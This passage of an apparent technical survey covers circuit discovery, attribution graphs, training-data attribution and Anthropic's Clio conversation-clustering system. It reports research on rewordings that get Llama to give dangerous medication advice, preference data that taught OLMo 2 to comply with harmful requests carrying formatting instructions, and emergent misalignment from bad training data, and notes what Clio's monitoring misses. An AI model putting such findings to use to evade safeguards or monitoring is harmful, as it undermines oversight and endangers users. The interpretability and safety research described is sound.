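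1. Score every connection on every prompt. The direct method takes what one connection carries, swaps in what it carries on a counterfactual prompt that lacks the clue to the answer, and measures how the output changes. This needs a run of the model for every connection, so most researchers estimate the effect from gradients.
2. Average each connection's scores over all the prompts.
3. Keep the connections with the highest averages.
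4. Run this circuit on new prompts and measure its faithfulness. Researchers usually look for the smallest circuit that reaches about 80%.

The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $G$ is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the output favours the right token over a wrong one, measured in logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. For $m(C)$, the circuit runs normally and everything outside it takes its values from the counterfactual prompt. For $m(\varnothing)$, the whole model takes its values from the counterfactual prompt.

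For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the counterfactual version replaces the second "John" with an unrelated name. If the margin of "Mary" over "John" is 5 in the full model, 4 in the circuit and 1 in the empty circuit, the faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.75. A score above 1 means that the circuit has a larger margin for the right answer than the full model does, and a negative score means that it has a smaller margin than the empty circuit.

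The formula needs a correct token, a wrong token and a matching counterfactual prompt. All three are easy to write for addition, but an open-ended conversation rarely has a single correct next token.

### Tracing one prompt instead

An attribution graph does not use this averaging. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) uses a version in which a transcoder replaces the model's MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs an MLP's output from that MLP's input, so its latents describe a step of computation. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Each connection is weighted by how much one node directly contributes to another. A researcher can start from one possible next token, follow the weights backwards and add up each latent's influence over all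 paths.

The resulting graph is much more detailed than a list of attention heads and MLPs, but it covers only one prompt. A researcher with a thousand prompts gets a thousand graphs and still has to find out what they have in common.

### A faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms

Averaging gives one circuit per dataset, whether or not the model handles all the prompts in the same way. To test what happens when it doesn't, Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with entity binding, a task in which the prompt lists several objects and the box each one is in, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the top 5% of connections each time.

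| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of the two separate circuits fails on the other's task, which suggests that Llama uses a different mechanism for each task. But the circuit found on the mixture does well on both, and its scores don't show that it covers two mechanisms.

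Suppose, for example, that connection X scores 8 on addition and 0 on entity binding, Y scores 0 on addition and 8 on entity binding, and Z scores 3 on both. In an even mixture of the two tasks, X, Y and Z average 4, 4 and 3, so a two-connection circuit consists of X and Y, although no prompt relies on both. If only 10% of the prompts are additions, X averages 0.8 and drops out, and the circuit no longer explains addition.

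Faithfulness only tests whether a circuit is enough to reproduce the model's answers, not whether every part of the circuit matters for every input. In the earlier loan network, for example, the income and debt units together reproduce every decision, but only the debt unit matters for high earners.

The mixing result held up fairly well. Across ten combinations of model and task pair, every half-and-half circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while circuits from a single task scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. Rai and colleagues also found the same pattern in GPT-2 when they used the direct method of replacing each connection. With a cruder gradient estimate, the pattern appeared in seven of nine combinations. In one of the exceptions, the circuit from addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so in effect it covered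 only addition. They conclude that discovery can merge mechanisms without faithfulness revealing it, but do not say that it always will.

They also varied the proportions of the mixture in steps of 10 percentage points. In GPT-2, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of the Mary-and-John task's own circuit only once that task made up 30% of the prompts, and matched it at 40%. The smallest share they tried was 10%, and many behaviours that a monitor would look for are far rarer than that.

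The make-up of the mixed circuits is weaker evidence than it seems for Rai and colleagues' view that these circuits combine two mechanisms. In the circuit for the addition and entity-binding mixture, 28% of the connections were also in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A connection's average over an even mixture is roughly the mean of its averages on the two tasks, so nearly every connection that ranks near the top for the mixture will rank high on at least one of the tasks.

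### Different mechanisms within one task

Nobody would accidentally mix addition with questions about boxes. The more practical concern is that a single task may contain several mechanisms. To look for them, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, with 600 prompts for finding each circuit and 200 for testing it. The variants changed the wording, the number of items or the type of name, but not the task itself. The researchers then tested whether the circuit $C_i$ from one variant works on the test prompts $D_j$ of another. The shortfall is

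$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j),$$

which compares the borrowed circuit with the variant's own. A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than chance variation between test samples would normally produce.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John (indirect object identification) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
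| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. This total reflects entity binding more than tasks in general, because 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, and many of those reuse the same few circuits.

The one-way cases are hard to interpret. For example, when Qwen2.5 7B had to name the eighth item in a list, the circuit found on first-item questions scored 0.27, against 0.93 for the circuit found on eighth-item questions. But the eighth-item circuit did better on first-item questions than the first-item circuit did (1.22 against 0.80). Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other or that the two may partly overlap.

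A one-way transfer may also reflect a poor circuit rather than a second mechanism. In GPT-2, for example, the circuit for passive sentences scored 0.52 on its own variant, while a circuit from active sentences that name the giver first scored 0.85 on the same passive sentences. The passive circuit scored too low on those active sentences, so the pair counts as a one-way transfer.

Rai and colleagues rely most on the seven pairs that fail both ways, but some of these failures are much clearer than others. In all three models, circuits didn't transfer properly in either direction between names like "Mary" and "John" and letters, as in "Person X" and "Person Y". In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, against 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. In one of Qwen's entity-binding failures, the transferred circuit scored 0.96, which counts as a failure only because the variant's own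 circuit scored 1.08. A score of 1 matches the full model, so the transferred circuit was closer to the model's behaviour than the variant's own circuit.

The circuits' connections show a similar pattern. Overlap is the share of two circuits' combined connections that appear in both. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlap by only 0.58, so the differences between the circuits in one-way pairs could be mostly noise. The overlap is somewhat lower for the seven pairs that failed both ways.

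### Clustering the prompts before looking for circuits

Rai and colleagues propose a simple change to the workflow, which they call Data-driven Circuit Discovery: divide the prompts into groups before averaging. Any grouping method will do. Theirs clusters prompts by which connections matter for each one:

1. Score every connection on each prompt, as usual, but keep the scores separate.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. This gives a long list of ones and zeros.
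3. Reduce each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Choose the number of clusters. The gap statistic does this by comparing how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in data without any structure.
5. Group the prompts with k-means.
6. Find one circuit for each group with the ordinary method.

When the dataset mixed different tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2, the method divided the Mary-and-John prompts and the repeated sequences into seven clusters. Circuits from the sequence clusters were faithful on sequences and scored near zero on almost all the other prompts, and circuits from the Mary-and-John clusters showed the reverse pattern. When the researchers split the same prompts at random, each group's circuit worked on both tasks.

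These results show that the clusters are informative, but the test was easy. A random split is a weak baseline, and an ordinary text embedding would probably also separate sentences about Mary and John from repeated token sequences.

Variants of a single task are a harder test. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction, between 87% and 100% of the prompts fell into clusters where one variant dominated, compared with 50% for random groups. Four of these pairs had circuits that clearly covered different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker separation. Random splits produced such a separation for two of the seven. For all the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random splits.

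The researchers also made the method's task easier by setting the number of clusters to the number of variants, which someone exploring real data wouldn't know. When they used the gap statistic to choose the number instead, it typically gave ten clusters for two or three variants.

Rai and colleagues treat a cluster as a hypothesis that its prompts share a mechanism, and the faithfulness of the cluster's circuit on different prompts can support or undermine that hypothesis. They leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster and what to do with clusters that nobody can describe.

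### Families of prompt-specific circuits

Another approach is to find a complete circuit for each prompt and then see which circuits are similar. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) makes this practical with ACC++, a method that needs only one run of the model per prompt and no counterfactual prompts.

ACC++ finds the signals that make an attention head attend from one token to another. It splits the information at those tokens into the contributions of earlier components, then splits each contribution along the directions to which the head responds. Each pair of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. The method ranks the signals by their effect on the head's attention and removes them in that order until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become connections in the circuit. ACC++ starts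 with the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards, repeating the procedure for every head it reaches.

On the Mary-and-John task, the circuits formed distinct families according to the prompt's format. In GPT-2, a circuit's family depended heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M, another small model, it depended on smaller changes in wording. Heads in different families received different signals, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name.

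Rai and colleagues' clusters support the GPT-2 result. In that model, their method put most prompts that begin "When Mary and John" in one cluster and most that begin "When John and Mary" in another. So two quite different methods found the same division in GPT-2, which is better evidence than either provides alone. In Qwen and Llama, the two orders shared a cluster, so a researcher can't assume that one model's cohorts apply to another.

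A language model can describe some of the signals in words. A signal counted as interpretable if a statistical test showed that its description fit the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. This was true of 63% of signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in the larger Gemma 2 2B. ACC++ also tests something narrower than the faithfulness formula does, because it checks whether removing the signals changes where a head attends, and attention can change without changing the answer.

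### Describing many attribution graphs at once

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) keeps the prompts together and clusters the parts of the model instead. It builds an attribution graph of individual MLP neurons for each prompt in a dataset, then gives every neuron two profiles per prompt. The first records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second records how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.

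Two neurons count as similar if both profiles match. If $a$ is the cosine similarity of their input profiles and $b$ that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero, their similarity on a prompt is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

For $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. It therefore keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in different directions. ADAG averages the similarity over all prompts in which both neurons appear, and spectral clustering then sorts the neurons into groups called supernodes. One language model writes candidate descriptions of each supernode, and another predicts the supernode's profiles from each description. ADAG keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

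Arora and colleagues tested ADAG on questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", for which earlier researchers had worked out by hand that a model first recalls the state and then its capital. ADAG sorted the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B into 64 supernodes. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a supernode labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off the supernode for the first word of a capital city made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Both effects fit the labels and the two-step account, although switching off most of the other supernodes had little effect.

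For eight groups of neurons that researchers had picked by hand, the language model's descriptions scored about as well as an expert's on inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and better on outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favours the language model because the researchers used the best of its 20 attempts, chosen by the same score.

ADAG can also help explain why a model behaves differently across a cohort. One prompt sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about medication, and more than 150 rewordings do so at rates ranging from 0% to 88.5%. Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons active on these prompts into 20 supernodes. One supernode, which responds to the word "pills", tended to contribute more on rewordings with lower success rates (correlation −0.70). Switching it off on the original prompt raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, though it also raised the share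 of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

The correlation identifies the supernode as a possible reason for the differences between prompts, and the intervention confirms that it matters for at least one prompt. But ADAG still averages over prompts when it forms supernodes, so two neurons that behave identically on half the prompts and have nothing in common on the rest get the same similarity as two that are half alike on every prompt.

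### Pooling over paraphrases

Friedman and Song offer a more direct way to combine attribution graphs. Their method edits a fact in a model, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and scores latents by how much their role in the graph changes. To avoid depending on one wording, their software can repeat this for $m$ paraphrases. It adds up a latent's scores across the tokens of each paraphrase, divides by the median for that paraphrase, and combines the results $\Phi_i(p)$ with a power mean:

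$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p}\Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The exponent $\rho$ determines which latents rank highly. Suppose one latent scores 1 on each of four paraphrases, while another scores 4 on one of them and 0 on the rest. An ordinary average gives both a score of 1. With $\rho = 1/2$, which Friedman and Song call breadth, the first latent still gets 1 but the second gets 0.25. With $\rho = 2$, which they call peak, the first again gets 1 but the second gets 2. Comparing the two settings would distinguish latents that matter for the fact in general from those that matter for one wording.

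The software discards any latent that becomes more active on some paraphrases and less active on others. This removes noise, but it would also remove the clearest sign that the model treats two wordings differently. Friedman and Song released this tool without evaluating it, so we don't know whether either setting finds better latents.

### Many answers to one prompt

A cohort can also consist of different answers to the same prompt. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 answers from Qwen3 8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They represented every answer by an embedding of its meaning and by a vector of how much each transcoder latent active on the prompt contributed to the answer's tokens. Their method then groups the answers by minimising

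$$H(C)+\beta\big[\gamma D_{\text{meaning}}+(1-\gamma)D_{\text{mechanism}}\big].$$

$H(C)$ is the entropy of the clustering, which rises as the answers spread over more clusters. Each $D$ measures how far the answers are from the centre of their cluster, in meaning or in mechanism. A larger $\beta$ produces more clusters, and $\gamma$ sets how much meaning counts relative to mechanism. The algorithm starts with one cluster and splits or removes clusters whenever that lowers the total.

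For the question of who sang "If God was one of us", a small $\beta$ gave three clusters of answers: solo artists with the song title in bold, bands with a list of members, and plain answers without bold type. Qwen invented many different singers, and the names varied widely within each cluster. The clusters therefore reflected the style of the answers more than their content, and grouping the answers by singer would have missed this.

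The method gave a lower combined $D$ than k-means on meaning or mechanism alone in 94% of comparisons, which is expected because k-means isn't designed to minimise the combination. A better test was to take a typical answer from each cluster, strengthen or weaken the 5 or 10 latents that contributed most to it, and check whether Qwen's preference for the whole cluster changed to match. The rank correlation between the strength of the intervention and the change in preference was 0.20 to 0.35, depending on the settings. It was 0.10 to 0.22 when the latents came from a random answer in the same cluster, and close to zero for clusters based on meaning alone, so including mechanism clearly helps, though the effect is modest.

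### Different circuits with a common core

The evidence so far favours splitting cohorts up, but Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found more agreement between prompts. They studied linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept such as toxicity in a model's activations. For each prompt, they built an attribution graph that explains the probe's score instead of the next token. The graphs differed from prompt to prompt, mostly in their edges, but the latents that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random latent across 100 prompts.

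This suggests a shared core, but the comparison may overstate its size. A latent that appears in only a few graphs can hardly predict scores across 100 prompts, so choosing the best predictors favours common latents. Some of these latents may also reflect the kind of text rather than the concept. For example, the most informative latent for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active on positive and negative prompts.

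The core that a model shares across inputs for detecting a concept may also differ from the one it uses to answer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the latents that appeared only in the toxicity probe's graphs cut the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Removing the latents that appeared only in the next-token graphs changed the next token on every prompt but barely affected the probe score.

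Still, Rai and colleagues' results also fit the idea of a common core. Even the seven pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in either direction had overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48, while two random circuits of the same size would overlap by about 0.03. Circuits can also share parts and still work differently. When Franco and colleagues gave models the Mary-and-John task in four languages, the circuits reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. Related languages had more similar circuits.

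## Tracing a behaviour to groups of training examples

A circuit shows how a model produces a behaviour, but not which part of the training data made the model behave that way on a whole class of inputs. As with a single example, the ideal test is to remove a group, retrain the model and measure the change. If $D$ is the training data, $G$ is the group, and $m$ is how often the resulting model shows the behaviour on the cohort, the effect of removing the group is

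$$m(D\setminus G)-m(D).$$

Suppose the bank's model refuses 90% of low earners, and a copy trained without the loans from one bad year refuses 30%. Removing those loans lowers the refusal rate by 60 percentage points. Two training runs on the same data can also differ by chance, so a careful test repeats the training several times and compares the result with the effect of removing the same number of loans chosen at random.

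In practice, researchers use approximations to find promising groups and then, at best, retrain to check a few of them.

### Adding up the influence of single examples

An influence function estimates what removing one example would do, without retraining. The estimate for a group is the sum over its members:

$$\hat{I}(G)=\sum_{i\in G}\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

$\theta$ is the vector of trained weights, $f$ measures the behaviour, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how sharply that loss rises as the weights change. $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ estimates how the weights would change if example $i$ were removed from training, and $\nabla f$ converts that into a change in behaviour.

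Summing the individual estimates can misstate a group's effect even in a very simple model. Suppose a model always predicts the average of its 100 training values, 20 of which are 10 and the rest 0, so it predicts 2. The influence function estimates that removing one of the 10s would lower the prediction by (10 − 2)/100, or 0.08, so the sum for all 20 is 1.6. But removing all 20 lowers the prediction to 0, a change of 2. The sum is too low because the formula keeps $H$ fixed, whereas each removal leaves fewer examples in the average, so the next removal changes it more.

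*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested how well the summed influence estimates of individual training examples predict the effect of removing them as a group. For each of five datasets, the study retrained logistic regression models without each of 1,700 groups, which contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. The sums usually underestimated the real effects, often by a lot, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99.

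Summed influence isn't guaranteed to rank groups well. Its error is largest when few of the remaining examples resemble the removed ones, so two groups with the same summed influence can have very different effects. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the sum had the opposite sign to a more accurate estimate. They left open whether their results carry over to neural networks.

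### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel learns the effects of training examples from many actual retrainings. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, describe the procedure. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record its output on one test input $x$. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset $S'$:

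$$f(x,S')\approx\sum_{i\in S'}\theta_{x,i}.$$

The weight $\theta_{x,i}$ is the estimated contribution of training example $i$ to the output on $x$. To estimate the effect of removing a group, researchers add up its members' weights and reverse the sign.

TRAK (Park et al., 2023) needs far fewer trained models. It treats a network as approximately linear near its trained weights, compresses each example's gradient with a random projection, and estimates influence in this simpler model.

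A common test for such methods is the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well the attributions predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026). A high score is encouraging, but random subsets are a poor test of coherent groups. If ten training examples are near copies and each subset contains half of the data, all ten are missing from only about one subset in 1,024, so the fitted weights contain almost no information about the effect of removing all ten.

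### Dividing the credit among three clusters

Shapley values deal with this kind of redundancy by adding whole groups in every possible order, in the same way that SHAP adds features. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply them to predefined subsets of the training data. If $f_S$ is the model's output after training on the subsets in $S$, the value of subset $k$ is the average of

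$$f_{S\cup\{k\}}-f_S$$

over all orders, where $S$ contains the subsets that come before $k$.

Brandsæter and Glad explain single predictions, but the output can also be a rate on a cohort. Suppose the bank sorts its past loans into three clusters. A and B contain very similar defaults by low earners, from two different branches, and C contains loans that high earners repaid. A model that sees A, B or both refuses 60% of low earners. Adding C to any of these raises the rate to 90%, while C alone gives a rate of 0%, as does no data at all. The contributions, in percentage points, are:

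| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 20 |

The averages add up to 90, the refusal rate of the full model. Removing one cluster at a time would have been misleading. The model still refuses 90% of low earners when only A or only B is removed, so C would look like the only cluster that matters, even though the model refuses nobody when both A and B are removed.

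But a Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of a deletion. A has a value of 35, yet deleting A alone changes nothing, so a bank that wants to change its model still has to test the deletion it plans to make. The calculation also requires a trained model for every combination of clusters, which is seven models for three clusters and 1,023 for ten. Brandsæter and Glad therefore average over a random sample of orders.

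### Comparing two training procedures

Datamodels can also show how two ways of training on the same data produce different models. ModelDiff, the method of Shah and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. Compute a datamodel for every test input under each training procedure, and scale each one to length 1.
2. Subtract from the first procedure's datamodel the part that points in the same direction as the second's.
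3. Run principal component analysis on the remainders. Each component is a weighted group of training examples that matters mainly under the first procedure.
4. Collect the test inputs whose remainders align best with a component, and look for what they share.

Suppose the prediction for a photograph of a spider depends on two training images, with weights (0.8, 0.6) under the first procedure and (1, 0) under the second. The remainder is (0, 0.6), so only the second training image has a nonzero weight.

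Shah and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with and without data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and flipped copies of the training images. One component led to photographs of spiders on webs in the test set. The researchers then pasted a web onto random images, which raised confidence in "spider" by 15% on average for models trained with augmentation, but by only 1% for models trained without it. Augmentation improved overall accuracy from 81% to 89%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the greater reliance on webs.

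The results with pasted webs confirm that the two kinds of model use webs differently. Confirming which training images caused this difference would require retraining the models without those images.

### The phrase that Tulu-3 learned

A pattern in the training data can suggest a behaviour before anyone notices it in the model. Jiang and colleagues looked for such patterns in 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B into the chat model Tulu-3. They paired sparse-autoencoder latents active on the prompts with latents active on the responses. Latents for mathematics, lists and the typesetting language LaTeX in prompts were correlated with latents for "hope" in responses.

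This strange correlation arose from mathematics problems whose answers included the sentence "I hope it is correct". A language model that read the data directly didn't find the pattern. The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data, but it is unclear whether Tulu-3's developers wanted their model to learn it.

Jiang and colleagues then compared parts of the dataset and identified five features of prompts that might trigger the phrase. They tested Tulu-3 on new prompts that varied these features. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character. Some coding questions with both features also triggered the phrase, although it makes less sense there, while single-part questions without a character triggered it less. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, another chat model built from the same base model, never used the phrase.

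This is good evidence that Tulu-3 learned the phrase from its fine-tuning data, because few other sources could explain such a specific habit. But prompting a finished model can't show which examples were necessary. Retraining without the multi-part problems, and then without the problems about characters, would separate their effects.

### Removing the examples and retraining

Several recent studies do retrain, and many of them examine emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They ranked the examples with influence functions, removed a fifth of them and retrained 12 times for each filter, varying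 the initial weights and the order of the data.

Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth barely changed it. The ranking is therefore informative, but a five-point drop seems small for removing the most influential fifth of the data.

Redundancy is a likely reason. A random 5% of the advice produced at least as much misalignment as the full dataset, so after any deletion plenty of examples remained to produce the same behaviour. Differences were much clearer when the researchers trained on small groups instead of removing them. Training on the most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower.

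The ranking was also partly specific to the model. Scores from one model helped filter data for other models, but not as well as each model's own scores did.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, attribute a trait to groups of training examples. They replace $f$ in the influence formula with the activation of a direction that stands for the trait, such as malice. They then group the training examples by the sparse autoencoder latents they activate, and find the groups that most influence the trait. For a model's violent answer to a question about revenge, the most influential groups according to ordinary influence functions were about legal terms, tax relief and food, which matched incidental details of the text. According to Concept Influence, they were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups and retraining changed the trait more when Concept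 Influence had selected the groups.

These studies use deliberately harmful data, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traces a problem that arose by accident. During preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests if the prompt also contained a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. For each pair, Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the rejected response's average activation from the preferred one's. They then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the change in the model's own responses during training.

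Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the rate of harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs cut it by 78%, which suggests many of the pairs were mislabelled.

The largest reduction in harmful responses, 84%, came from grouping the data by which of twenty language models had written the responses, then removing every pair that involved any of the four worst models. Comparing this with the 63% isn't fair, because removing those pairs probably discarded much more data. If the twenty models contributed equally, about 37% of pairs would involve at least one of the four, compared with the 8% removed in the first test. It's also uncertain which four models should be removed, since each of the four ranking methods the researchers tried picked a different set.

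Other studies, such as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), validate attribution by planting problem examples in the data and checking how highly a method ranks them. This takes less compute than retraining but doesn't measure how much the examples affect the model's behaviour. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice, a harmfulness classifier identified the bad advice almost perfectly, and influence functions were less accurate. Yet filtering by influence changed the retrained model's misalignment at least as much as filtering with the classifier.

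### Behaviours that survive filtering

Attribution works much less well for the general habits of a chat assistant. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove such habits from OLMo 3 by deleting the fine-tuning examples that seemed most responsible. For most behaviours, choosing examples with language-model judges, probes, activations or influence functions worked no better than deleting them at random. Deleting 10% of the data didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern".

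The same methods did work on a mixture of harmless and misalignment-inducing data, so they weren't simply broken. Training on coding problems alone also reproduced most of the habits. One explanation is that the model learned in earlier training how assistants talk, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings this out. If so, no group within the fine-tuning data is responsible, but a search of only that data will still rank some group highest.

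*Where do LLM values come from* raises the related objection that every behaviour has a most influential training example, but usually other examples push the opposite way, and attribution scores don't explain why the first kind had more effect. In that study, a random 1% of the training data was about as useful as all of it for predicting changes in a model's values, which suggests that the relevant signal was spread thinly across the dataset. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for traits planted in 5% of the data, where deleting the tokens linked to a trait was less reliable for broad traits than for narrow ones.

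A group can also appear unimportant because it is based on the wrong property. Goodfire's preference data contained many harmful requests, but in some pairs the preferred response complied and in others it refused. Grouping the pairs by topic would put both kinds together, and their effects could largely cancel when the whole group is removed. Grouping them by the difference between the two responses separates the two kinds.

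Retraining can expose these mistakes, but it takes so much computation that only a limited number of groups can be tested. The retraining checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Faster attribution methods speed up the search for groups to test, but not the retraining. Kowal and colleagues' quickest method scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, but it sometimes failed completely when the harmful training data looked very different from the behaviour it caused. In one such case, the model had learned malicious behaviour from incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems.

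## Summarising and clustering conversations with a language model

Circuits and training-data attribution help explain a behaviour that somebody has already noticed. A company that runs a chat assistant often doesn't know which behaviours to look for, and nobody can read the millions of messages users send each day. Anthropic built Clio for this situation, and the *Clio* paper describes the process in enough detail to follow a single conversation through it.

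### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Maria tells Claude that Riverside Bank refused her a loan because she earns only $20,000, and asks for help with an appeal. Claude drafts a letter that cites a nonexistent regulation.

1. Extract facets. A facet is one attribute of a conversation. Ordinary code can count the messages, while a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers questions such as what the user's overall request is. Its instructions limit it to two sentences and rule out names and other proper nouns. Maria's conversation becomes "write a letter appealing a refused loan". Other facets record that it is in English and has four messages.
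2. Embed one facet. A separate model turns the summary of Maria's request into a vector of 768 numbers.
3. Cluster the vectors with k-means. Maria's conversation joins 140 others about similar letters.
4. Describe each cluster. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of up to ten words, such as "Write letters disputing decisions by banks". The outside summaries help it avoid a name that would fit the neighbouring clusters equally well.
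5. Build a hierarchy. Claude proposes broader categories for groups of similar clusters, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to one category and renames the categories to fit their contents. Maria's cluster goes under "Draft formal letters and complaints", which goes under "Help with writing and correspondence".
6. Display the result. An analyst can browse the clusters as a tree or a map, and colour them by another facet, such as language.

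The analyst sees the cluster's name, description and size, but not Maria's conversation. The invented regulation is missing too, because the summary in step 1 covered only her request.

Anthropic chose k-means even though it found that conversations, much like the sentences Okcu and colleagues clustered, form a continuum. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because people could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

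The hierarchy shrinks by the same factor at every level. With $L$ levels, $n_{\text{base}}$ clusters at the bottom and $n_{\text{top}}$ categories at the top, the factor is

$$\left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}.$$

For 1,000 clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, this is 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

### What the accuracy tests measured

Anthropic first checked the steps separately. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and the main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong there.

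In the main test, which covered the whole process, Anthropic wrote 20 categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate subcategories and then 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of the conversations to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. It was 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 categories of harmful topics. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the analysis and the quality of the test conversations.

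In the test that produced the 94%, Clio formed the small clusters by itself, but the researchers then gave it the 20 correct categories and had it assign each cluster to one of them. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well Clio discovers categories. When Clio also had to generate the categories, most of the results were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

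The synthetic conversations were also easier to sort than real ones. Claude wrote each one to fit a single subcategory, whereas Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10% of real Claude.ai conversations span several topics. Clio puts each of those in one cluster. The average category in the test had almost 1,000 conversations, so the result provides little evidence about rare topics.

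### What a run costs

*Clio* estimates that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 at 2024 prices. Reading the conversations accounts for $45.00 of this, naming the clusters for $3.75 and building the hierarchy for $0.06. The estimate assumes that conversations average 1,000 tokens and that Claude writes one 100-token summary of each.

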